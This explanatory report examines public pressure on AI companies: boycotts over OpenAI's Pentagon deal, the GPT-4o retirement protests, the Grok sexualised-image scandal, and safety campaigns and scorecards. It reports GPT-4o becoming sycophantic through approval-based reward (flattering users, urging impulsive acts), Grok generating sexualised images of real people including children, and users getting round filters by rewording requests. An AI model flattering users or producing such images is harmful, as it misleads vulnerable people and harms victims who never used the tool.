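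The organisers also thought OpenAI was financially weak. It was spending far more than it earned, its market share was slipping, and many of its users were young and progressive. They reasoned that losing a modest number of users might frighten its executives, and that executives elsewhere would "think twice" before supporting Trump.

The theory was right about how easily users could switch. Claude's rise would have been impossible if switching had been difficult, and Anthropic made it easier with a feature for importing a user's saved information from another chatbot. MediaPost was more sceptical, arguing that boycotts seldom work even when people understand what they are buying and have alternatives, and that most AI consumers have neither that understanding nor an alternative. The small share of users who left supports that view. Many of them were probably on the free plan, so their departure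 saved OpenAI the cost of serving them but also reduced the audience for the advertisements it had begun to test.

Users who switched from ChatGPT to Claude rewarded Anthropic, but they didn't take any capability away from the military. The Pentagon lost Claude because the government and Anthropic fell out, and it then obtained OpenAI's models. If the boycott had forced OpenAI out too, the Pentagon could have turned to Elon Musk's xAI, which was also working on classified networks. Altman told staff that xAI would say, "We'll do whatever you want", according to Newser's *Altman to OpenAI Staff*. He had an interest in saying so, but whether or not he was honest, the Pentagon needed only one willing supplier.

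The campaign's own advice had the same problem. The campaign recommended Gemini as well as Claude, yet Farrant describes Anthropic as the last major AI firm that had not supplied a new internal military network, which implies that Google already had. Hirschman's warning about exit applies only partly, because Anthropic did behave differently on two points. People who cared about those points had a reason to choose Claude, but choosing it also meant supporting a developer that was proud of its military work.

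A buycott can still matter by offsetting the revenue a company loses when it refuses a demand. Anthropic's lost contract was worth up to $200 million. About 833,000 new subscribers paying $20 a month would bring in that much in a year. Claude may well have gained that many, though the "supply chain risk" label could also cost Anthropic other business. The next developer to face such a demand will know that refusing can attract customers, but also that the government may respond as it did to Anthropic, with a lost contract and a "supply chain risk" label.

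## How users won back GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT and promised one day later to bring it back. It gave way to users faster than it later did over its Pentagon contract, which took three days to revise. The users who left ChatGPT over that contract wanted OpenAI to accept tighter limits, but for those who wanted GPT-4o back, their demand may have worked against safety, because OpenAI considered the model worse at protecting vulnerable users.

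### Sycophancy and the thumbs-up button

A sycophantic model flatters its users and agrees with them even when they are wrong. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes such a model as pursuing human approval single-mindedly, for example by making its answers look better without improving them.

Training can produce this habit without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores, called reward signals, can measure whether an answer is accurate or safe, or whether users liked it. But people often like to hear that they are right, and they usually rate advice before they know how it turned out.

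A simple formula shows how much depends on the weight given to approval:

total score = (1 − w) × Q + w × U

An answer's overall score is (1 − w)Q + wU, where Q is its quality by the developer's main measures, U is users' approval, and w is the weight on approval. Suppose someone asks whether to leave a secure job to sell candles. A cautious answer gets 8 for quality and 4 for approval, and a gushing one gets 5 and 9. The cautious answer scores higher overall if w is 0.2, by 7.2 to 5.8, but if w is 0.5 the gushing one scores higher, by 7 to 6, and training will push the model towards flattery.

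User ratings seem to have helped make GPT-4o more sycophantic in April 2025. On 25 April OpenAI finished releasing an update that made the model validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it had changed several things at once, so the ratings' role is likely but not proven.

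Users' approval also helped the update pass testing, as the small group who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the favourable numbers. Within two days of the release, OpenAI had changed its mind because of user feedback and internal data, and on 28 April it began restoring the earlier version. It said it would treat personality problems as a reason to block future launches. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

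### Removed on Thursday, promised back on Friday

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and retired eight older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which had been the default for 451 days. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, pointed out that OpenAI gave no notice period. The old models disappeared from an account as soon as it received GPT-5.

Complaints about GPT-5 filled a question session that OpenAI held on Reddit. Users compared the model to an "overworked secretary", and one wrote, "I literally lost my only friend overnight with no warning" (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). On 8 August Altman replied, "ok, we hear you all on 4o", and promised to restore GPT-4o for subscribers and monitor how many used it. By 12 August every paying user had it back, and Altman promised "plenty of notice"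 before any future removal. Free users still had only GPT-5 (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits*).

The protest almost certainly caused this concession. OpenAI (2026) later wrote that it had brought the model back after "a subset of Plus and Pro users", the two main groups of subscribers, said they needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

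The concession was also easy to make. OpenAI was still running GPT-4o for software developers through its programming interface (API), so it only had to put an option back in a menu. The critics had one clear demand. Many of them were paying subscribers, and Ticong (2025) reported in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* that some were cancelling. Bad press was also hurting the launch of OpenAI's most important product, and King found that companies respond to that kind of press. Altman could also blame the rollout of GPT-5 without admitting any fault in the model.

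### Friend, colleague and paid service

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts on X that used the protest hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed an attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Some posts did both, and more than half fitted none of the study's categories.

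Some users had given the model a name and believed that its character could not survive a change of model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. Another had relied on it as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice "a huge blow". Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely to use the language of rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but showed no statistically significant increase in the language of grief. This suggests that keeping the old model available for a while would have done more to address complaints about rights than to relieve grief, though people who write about choice may also tend to write about rights.

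The second study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), covers a much longer period. It uses 61,846 posts published between August 2025 and March 2026, in 38 languages and from 6,270 accounts. An AI model sorted the posts by theme, reason and demand. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% the way it responded, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement.

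Neither study shows what ordinary ChatGPT users thought, because both covered only people in the campaign, who posted often. Wu's checks on the AI sorting are also unfinished and so far cover only the reasons, in a sample of 200 posts.

The protesters had a good case on several points. They had paid for a service that included GPT-4o and lost it overnight, three months after OpenAI had promised to communicate better about changes to its models. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, cites a Forbes report that some autistic users relied on GPT-4o to sort out their feelings and put them into words. OpenAI also showed little tact. It had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the GPT-5 launch, and a member of its technical staff later posted "I hope it dies soon" about the model.

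A safety argument also supports the protesters. If a chatbot has become someone's main emotional support, taking it away without warning could harm the people a safer model is meant to protect. Willison cites Casey Fiesler, a professor who called the issue ethically complicated for this reason.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed (2026)*, a clinical comparison of several GPT models, suggests a less sympathetic reading of the protest, as grief over a broken attachment and "not a rational assessment of capability loss". That fits many of the posts, but not those from people whose work suffered. A grieving user's complaint about the notice given could still be reasonable.

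### Lawsuits and safety tests

Other people thought OpenAI should never have released GPT-4o in the form it did. Plaintiffs in seven lawsuits filed in California in November 2025 claim that OpenAI ignored internal warnings that the model was "dangerously sycophantic", Fortune (2025) reported. They also allege that ChatGPT drove people to suicide and harmful delusions. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, had already sued in August. They say OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations were but did not end them, according to Fortune (2025).

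These are allegations, and the California cases were still at an early stage in August 2026, when a judge approved the lawyers who will lead them, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

OpenAI's own figures partly support the critics. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That would be about a million people, based on the 700 million weekly users ChatGPT had that August. Clinicians also compared answers from GPT-4o and an updated GPT-5 in difficult conversations that suggested emotional reliance, and GPT-5 gave 42% fewer undesired answers.

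OpenAI chose these conversations because models were likely to fail in them, so the figures don't describe ordinary chats. It also defined which answers counted as undesired, and its experts agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. Part of the improvement may be what users disliked. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to steer users towards friends and family if they seem too attached to it, and someone who wants a companion could easily find that cold.

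A critic quoted by VentureBeat argued that the campaign was evidence that GPT-4o was dangerous, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they fought its retirement. But people also protest when they lose something that is good for them, so the strength of their feelings can't show whether GPT-4o was harming them.

### Did the customers press against safety?

On 26 August 2025, less than three weeks after OpenAI agreed to restore GPT-4o, its *Helping people when they need it most* reported that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at avoiding emotional reliance and sycophancy, and gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies. OpenAI was therefore selling subscribers a model that, by its own account, was less safe in these respects. The subscribers who switched back to GPT-4o were probably the most attached to it, and so the most likely to rely on it too much.

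But restoring GPT-4o reduced safety less than this suggests, because the GPT-5 that users rejected in August was much less safe than the version the clinicians tested later. On OpenAI's automated test of emotional reliance, the August version behaved as intended 50% of the time, compared with 97% for the October version.

OpenAI also limited the access to GPT-4o it had restored. In September it announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a more cautious model "regardless of which model a person first selected". Users noticed that GPT-4o sometimes seemed to be replaced by another model mid-chat, and began a new protest. OpenAI confirmed that it was switching models and kept doing so.

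That second protest opposed a safety measure much more directly. In 21% of the 27,560 posts in which Wu found a demand, users wanted OpenAI to stop or reverse changes to the model's behavior, including this switching and other safety restrictions. In 46%, they asked the company to explain itself and take responsibility, and in 12%, they asked for fair notice and a proper replacement. OpenAI could have met those last two demands without making any model less safe.

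### Why the retirement held

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. This gave users 15 days' notice, after Altman had promised "plenty of notice". OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models offered the warmth and creative help people had asked for.

The 0.1% figure understates how popular GPT-4o was among the people who could choose it. Petitioners objected that free users had no access and that ChatGPT kept switching subscribers to GPT-5, so they had to switch back manually. If 400 million people used ChatGPT on a typical day and 5% of them paid, 0.1% of all users would be 400,000 people, or 2% of those who paid, which is a lot of disappointed customers but still a small minority.

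Users protested more than they had in August. Wu found that posting peaked around the retirement, and an older petition to keep the model passed 20,000 signatures. On 28 February, the day ChatGPT uninstalls jumped in response to the Pentagon contract, more than 30 people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters with hundreds of paper cranes. OpenAI did not reverse its decision to retire the model.

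The protesters had little financial leverage over OpenAI. By October the petition had 23,930 signatures. If every signer had cancelled a $20 subscription, OpenAI would have lost about $480,000 a month, roughly an eighth of what it would lose from the 200,000 cancellations QuitGPT claimed. Many signers may not have been subscribers.

Their attachment also made it hard for them to threaten to leave. Lai found few posts about moving to another chatbot, since people who believed their companion existed only in GPT-4o had nowhere to take it. In Hirschman's terms, loyalty kept them complaining but took away the threat that makes managers listen. OpenAI had also avoided surprising users this time. Most of those who had complained in August about tone or creative work had probably moved on to the newer models.

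Lawsuits may have given OpenAI another reason to go ahead with the retirement. The day after the announcement, a judge ordered that 13 cases over ChatGPT's effects on mental health be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Keeping the model in ChatGPT could have led to more claims. But OpenAI mentioned neither the lawsuits nor any danger from GPT-4o in its notice, and it continued to offer versions of the model to developers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were already building their own substitutes before the retirement.

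Subscribers therefore kept GPT-4o for about six months. The protest may have had a more lasting effect on later models, since OpenAI said the feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. But OpenAI also removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. It will remove the last standard text versions of GPT-4o from the API on 14 January 2027. OpenAI gave developers three months' notice, although its policy promises at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require less.

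In July 2026, a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone could run it. The coalition argued that OpenAI's own 2024 assessment had rated the model low-risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and acting autonomously. Those ratings don't cover emotional reliance. Once the weights were public, OpenAI would no longer be able to redirect sensitive conversations or withdraw the model if it harmed someone.

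The coalition also asked OpenAI, at a minimum, to promise not to delete GPT-4o. Keeping a private copy would carry almost none of that risk, and Anthropic had already made a similar promise for its own models. 量子位 reported that OpenAI had not responded by October.

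## The outcry over Grok's sexualised images

The people who campaigned for GPT-4o wanted back a model they enjoyed using. In the scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, many of the people harmed had no part in using it. Around the turn of 2026, users of X, Musk's social network, had Grok alter photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images, which Grok then posted in public. By mid-January the company had restricted the tool. The case is a closer test of pressure on safety than OpenAI's Pentagon contract, because OpenAI's revised terms bound only one customer. (xAI now belongs to Musk's SpaceX and is called SpaceX Super Intelligence.)

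### Millions of images in eleven days

X put Grok's image-editing tools inside the social network in late 2025. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that a stranger could then take an ordinary photograph from someone's post, ask Grok to change it and share the result on X. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) wrote that Grok, unlike rival tools from OpenAI and Google, appears to have had no safeguards against making intimate images, and linked the surge in such images to the introduction of a "spicy mode".

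The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the CCDH randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok generated between 29 December and 9 January. From this sample, the CCDH estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, including 23,000 of children. The New York Times (2026) more cautiously estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualised images of women. The CCDH's figure is higher partly because it also counted men and children. A third study, by the research group AI Forensics, used 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok around New Year. Computer Weekly reported that 53% showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those images were of people who appeared to be women.

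Each image in the CCDH's sample represents 230 images, so the estimate of 23,000 images of children rests on about 100 sampled images. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true number could be between about 18,500 and 27,500. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, gives the figure as "at least" 23,000, but it is an estimate, not a minimum. The estimate also doesn't show how many children or adults were victims, since one person can appear in many images and Grok can draw people who don't exist.

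### The first two weeks of January

Musk at first joined in by reposting edited images of himself, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. Victims were already complaining. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, says she found sexualised images of herself under one of her posts on about 2 January and reported them to X. She alleges that X hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else, according to Bot Mutiny's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). She went to the police the next day, and they later advised her to make her account private.

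In its first public response, X put the responsibility on users who asked Grok for illegal content, as Cress and McMahon reported in *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X* (2026). The British regulator Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users (Ofcom, 2026), and X replied by the deadline. Around the same time, X limited some of Grok's image features to paying users. Fewer people could then ask for such images, but Grok could still make them for anyone who paid.

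Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. India, Malaysia and the United States also began inquiries, and Malaysia was among the countries that blocked Grok that month. Some governments lifted their blocks after the company introduced safety measures, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images, Triggers Global Outrage* (2026).

On 14 January Musk wrote that Grok's adult setting should allow some nudity of imaginary adults but not of real ones, with rules varying by region. The company blamed unexpected results on "adversarial hacking" and said it fixed such bugs immediately. Taylor Wessing (2026) reported that by the next morning X had announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. This time the restriction covered paying subscribers too, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into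 X over Grok sexualised imagery*.

The CCDH and The New York Times published their estimates, the best-known numbers of the scandal, on 22 January, too late to have caused the restrictions. The European Union opened its own investigation on 26 January, as announced in the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

### Did the restrictions work?

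The new restriction had large gaps. On the morning of 15 January, users in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still make images of real people in swimwear. Taylor Wessing noted that the change seemed to cover Grok's public replies on X but not the Grok assistant on the same site. The separate Grok app also reportedly kept undressing people in photographs.

Almost 30% of the images of children that the CCDH found were still available on X a week or more after someone had flagged them, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026).

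In April NBC News documented dozens of new cases from the previous month, but found far fewer images than in January. Some users had got round the restrictions by asking for different kinds of revealing clothing, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store*. In June an investigation found that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Officials in Virginia got inconsistent results when they tried the tool shortly before suing the company in November.

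The company therefore seems to have greatly reduced the abuse without ending it. The size of the reduction is uncertain because the January figures are estimates of everything Grok made, while the April figure includes only what reporters found. Ofcom might have a better answer, since it planned to test Grok on X in February and March using its own accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*.

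### Grok gained users

Estimates of Grok's use show no sign of a customer backlash. Its share of daily chatbot users reached a new high in January, according to Apptopia's figures in Blacker (2026), *ChatGPT Market Share Falls to 45% While Google Gemini Climbs to 25%*. Aigazine reported estimates of users and downloads from Similarweb, another company that tracks apps and websites.

| Grok | December 2025 | January 2026 |
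|---|---|---|
| Share of daily chatbot users (Apptopia) | 12% | 15.2% |
| Monthly users (Similarweb) | about 47 million | just over 60 million |
| Monthly downloads (Similarweb) | about 11 million | about 16 million |

Some of this growth would have happened anyway, since January was Grok's fourth consecutive month of growth. Some people may also have left in disgust while a larger number joined. But the scandal may have helped Grok by making it better known or attracting people who wanted the images. The Record says Grok's user base "exploded overnight" in December as users discovered what it would do. French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites.

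The plaintiffs in a class action against xAI allege that one abuser chose Grok because it was less restrictive, according to SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai's Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026). They also allege that Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, weakened its safeguards after users complained. Like some of the campaigners for GPT-4o, those users opposed a safety measure.

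There is little public evidence that advertisers influenced X's decision. In the most serious cases, though, Ofcom can ask a court to order advertisers or payment companies to withdraw from a platform.

### Apple and the regulators

Apple had far more leverage than any individual customer. In a letter to American senators, which NBC News obtained, it said it had contacted the teams behind X and Grok after receiving complaints and seeing news coverage. It found that both apps broke its rules, and it demanded a plan for better moderation. Apple rejected the first update because the changes didn't go far enough. It then accepted a new version of X but rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app from its store. Apple approved Grok only after further changes.

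Removal from Apple's App Store would have cut off a major source of Grok's downloads. Appfigures' *Another Billion Dollar Month* estimates that Grok had about 7 million App Store downloads in January and entered the store's top ten for the first time. If that estimate and Similarweb's are both right, the App Store accounted for roughly two-fifths of Grok's downloads that month. Apple could also check each new version before customers got it, whereas people who complained to X could only wait to see how the company responded.

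The order of events suggests that regulators and Apple influenced the company more than customers did. Victims' complaints and the first press reports produced only a warning to users. The first restriction came around Ofcom's deadline, and the broader one came two days after Ofcom opened its formal investigation. Apple's demands are harder to place in this sequence because the dates of its rejections are not public, but 9to5Mac thinks the demands help explain the series of confusing changes xAI announced. Governments that had blocked Grok could also offer to restore access in return for a fix.

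X's later behaviour fits this explanation. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that some accounts without a confirmed adult age could still access pornography on X, and that X made changes immediately after Ofcom raised the problem. The problem was not directly related to Grok, and few people outside Ofcom would have known about it, so public anger is unlikely to have caused the changes.

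Public outrage still mattered in January because it got others to act. Apple said it responded to complaints and news coverage, and Ofcom said it acted on "deeply concerning reports". Customers' influence over Grok was mostly indirect, as it often was in the boycotts King studied. Press coverage and official pressure grew along with the outrage, so nobody can measure exactly how much each contributed.

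Ofcom warned that British law restricts what it can do about standalone chatbots, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. The separate Grok app was one of the places where the January restriction failed, and also the app Apple rejected for longer. Apple could therefore put pressure on a product that Ofcom had trouble regulating, but only on Apple's own devices.

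### Why people who were not customers got a response

A boycott could do little for the victims. A woman who deleted her X account could not stop a stranger from uploading her photograph, and she would find it harder to see what people were doing with it. The users who requested the images got what they wanted, so the company had no commercial reason to refuse them. Economists call harm to someone outside a transaction an externality, and it is a standard argument for regulation.

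The victims had an unusual amount of evidence. Grok posted its images publicly under its own name, so researchers could sample thousands of them and journalists could show that the problem was real. Anyone on X could see them, whereas a reader can't verify that a human wrote a novel, even after reading it. The victims were also identifiable people who could describe what had happened to them, and many of the images were plausibly illegal under existing laws, so regulators didn't have to wait for new ones.

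The outcry was also helped by the fact that everyone could trace the images to one product. SCL noted a Times of London report that ChatGPT would also "digitally undress" women in photographs, but this drew much less attention. One likely reason is that ChatGPT gives its images to one user in a private conversation, while Grok put them under the victim's own post. Harms that customers cannot see are much less likely to cause this kind of outcry.

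### The model, its filters or its users

A developer can restrict a chatbot by retraining the model so that it no longer makes certain images, adding filters that check requests and results, or limiting who can use the tool. X's first restriction only limited who could use it. The second limited what Grok would do, which is a real safety measure, but it looks more like a filter than a retrained model.

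The main evidence that the restriction didn't come from retraining the model is that the same edit could fail in one part of X and work in another. The restriction also used geo-blocking, so the rules differed by country. A retrained model would normally behave the same way everywhere. The company may have changed the model later, since Apple required several rounds of changes and X has said it tightened its protections, but there is no public evidence that it did.

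Filters can work well, and a developer can add them much faster than it can retrain a model. They are also easier to remove, and users can look for requests that a filter doesn't recognise, as they did by asking for different clothing. Another proposed class action alleges that xAI uses Grok's abusive images to train it further, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If that is true, filtering Grok's answers would not fix the problem.

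The scandal may also have exposed how little the company put into prevention. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025. X's three annual risk reports under EU law never mentioned Grok, according to Vergnolle, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse images as a low risk. A lasting improvement would probably need more staff and better testing before release, and it isn't clear that X has promised either.

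### New law and unfinished cases

An EU ban on AI "nudification" took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers systems made for this purpose and systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*. Suitable measures include safe prompt design and abuse detection, Kitson (2026) reported in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. Developers can therefore comply by adding filters, without necessarily retraining their models. Like the Hollywood union contracts, the ban also binds a company's rivals. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule and would rather it enforced existing ones.

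The EU's investigation of X was still undecided in early December. Ofcom's was still open when it last updated the case on 14 October. By then Ofcom had narrowed the investigation to illegal content but had not issued even a provisional finding. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. So far, X has responded to the threat of penalties rather than to a fine over these images.

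Victims are also suing in the United States. A federal judge in California let a group of women sue without revealing their names, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. A judge also refused to pause their case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Al-Khatahtbeh filed a separate lawsuit in November. xAI still blames users, and in July it sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, as Moon reported in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (2026).

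On 23 November Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and the former xAI, alleging that they misled consumers about Grok's safeguards. Oregon's attorney general said the companies treated the lack of safety measures as "a feature, not a bug", according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026). X replied that it prohibits such images and that users deliberately bypassed its protections.

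Virginia can seek up to $2,500 for each wilful violation and Oregon up to $25,000, so 1,000 violations would cost at most $2.5 million in Virginia and $25 million in Oregon. Both states also want court orders against the alleged practices. Popular AI points out that the wording of an order would determine what the companies have to change and how freely their engineers can choose the fix.

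## Boycotts and campaigns that demand safer AI

The public could see the harm Grok did. Campaigners who fear worse failures, such as a model that helps someone attack a power grid, want developers to act before they happen. Some press a single company to publish a safety policy or follow the one it has. Others publicly grade companies or ask people to give up generative AI.

### One company and one demand

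Tyler Johnston came to AI from animal advocacy and brought its methods to the Midas Project, a non-profit he launched in June 2024. Animal-welfare campaigners pick one company, ask it for one specific change, and increase the publicity until it agrees. They started with small targets, such as local restaurants that served foie gras, and worked up to getting McDonald's to phase out eggs from caged hens.

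As in any boycott, the company weighs the cost of the campaign against the cost of the change campaigners demand. Suppose a lost subscriber costs a chatbot developer $240 a year. If publishing a safety policy costs $500,000, losing 2,100 subscribers for a year would cost the developer more than publishing it. If delaying a new model by a month costs $300 million, campaigners would have to drive away 1.25 million subscribers for a year to match that cost. Campaigners can therefore win a published policy much more easily than a slower release.

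The Midas Project's first target was Cognition, a start-up that makes coding agents, which write software with little supervision. Johnston (2024), in *Announcing The Midas Project*, complained that Cognition had told the public "virtually nothing" about whether or how it would check its products for risks. The Midas Project chose Cognition partly because a small company can't easily ignore a campaign. But Cognition built its agents on models that other companies had trained, so even a completely successful campaign would not have changed how frontier developers train their models. There is little public evidence that the campaign changed Cognition's testing.

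In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, a California law that had taken effect the month before. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they will prevent catastrophic risks. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "high" risk rating for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

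OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said a model needed the safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests had not shown this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. But it admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure such independence. A lawyer at Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous. California's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation.

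OpenAI had already explained its interpretation in the safety report it released with the model, so the explanation was not a concession to the Midas Project. The campaign did draw attention to a possible violation of the law, which could cost OpenAI millions of dollars in fines whether or not customers left. Johnston called the law's requirements low, since each company chooses its own safety plan. The risk of fines also gives companies a reason to write vague plans.

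OpenAI sent subpoenas, or legal demands for information, to several of its non-profit critics. Tyler Johnston discussed the subpoenas in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)* (2025). They suggest that the criticism bothered OpenAI, but they don't show that it changed how OpenAI tests its models.

### Grading the companies

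Scorecards put pressure on many companies at once by comparing them in public. The best known is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose July edition graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. The institute, a non-profit, organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models.

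For each edition, the institute collects companies' published documents, research papers and test results, and surveys the companies to fill in gaps. Seven outside experts then grade every company in each area. They judge the companies against a fixed standard rather than against one another, and each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential.

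The Future of Life Institute also published a two-page summary with each company's previous grade. The last column below covers "existential safety", a company's preparation for AI that could escape human control.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | July score (A = 4.0) | Existential safety, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
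| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

Small changes in these grades mean little. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02. If the six areas count equally, one expert raising OpenAI's grade by a full letter in one area would add 1 ÷ (7 × 6), or about 0.024, to its score, roughly enough to restore the C+. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral is far too large to explain this way.

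The experts who give the grades may also be harsher than other specialists would be. Several have campaigned publicly about the dangers of AI, and one runs Encode, the group whose lawyer criticised OpenAI over SB 53. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model behaves in use, since they also cover matters such as governance and transparency.

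### Did the grades change anything?

No company is known to have changed a safety practice because of the index. Meta has improved the most. It failed in the first edition in 2024, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety*, and has since published a more detailed safety framework. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also published or updated fuller frameworks, and the institute links this to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. The laws are therefore a more likely cause than the index.

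Bad publicity alone doesn't explain who improved, either. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), which covered the December 2025 edition, named Meta, DeepSeek and xAI in its headline as having some of the worst grades possible. By July, Meta's overall grade had risen, while DeepSeek and xAI had both fallen to an F.

While they were being graded, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped their most demanding pledges, which were to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Some made a pause depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that voluntary safety rules are eroding before governments have replaced them with anything durable. Anthropic kept the highest grade despite its retreat, and Claude gained American users that spring, so there is no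 sign that customers punished the company.

The index may still have influenced decisions that companies never explained, and some pledges might have become even weaker without it. It also gives campaigners specific demands. For example, it recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override the company's safety advisers, and that Google DeepMind make clear who can stop a release without needing executives' approval.

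### Gary Marcus calls for a boycott

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of chatbots, wants people to boycott all generative AI. On 9 September, Marcus (2026) argued in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* that frontier developers were knowingly doing something dangerous without the public's consent and had no serious plan for the risks. He quoted Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee who had just put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

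Marcus doubts that AI will wipe out humanity, but he worries about AI-designed pathogens, wars started or escalated by AI-generated disinformation, and attacks on critical infrastructure. He thinks the problem is the machines' unreliability rather than their intelligence. Chatbots rely on large language models, which choose words by probability, so they may answer well many times and then fail unexpectedly. Marcus would prefer deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input, and he points out that no search engine or route planner has ever hacked a website on its own.

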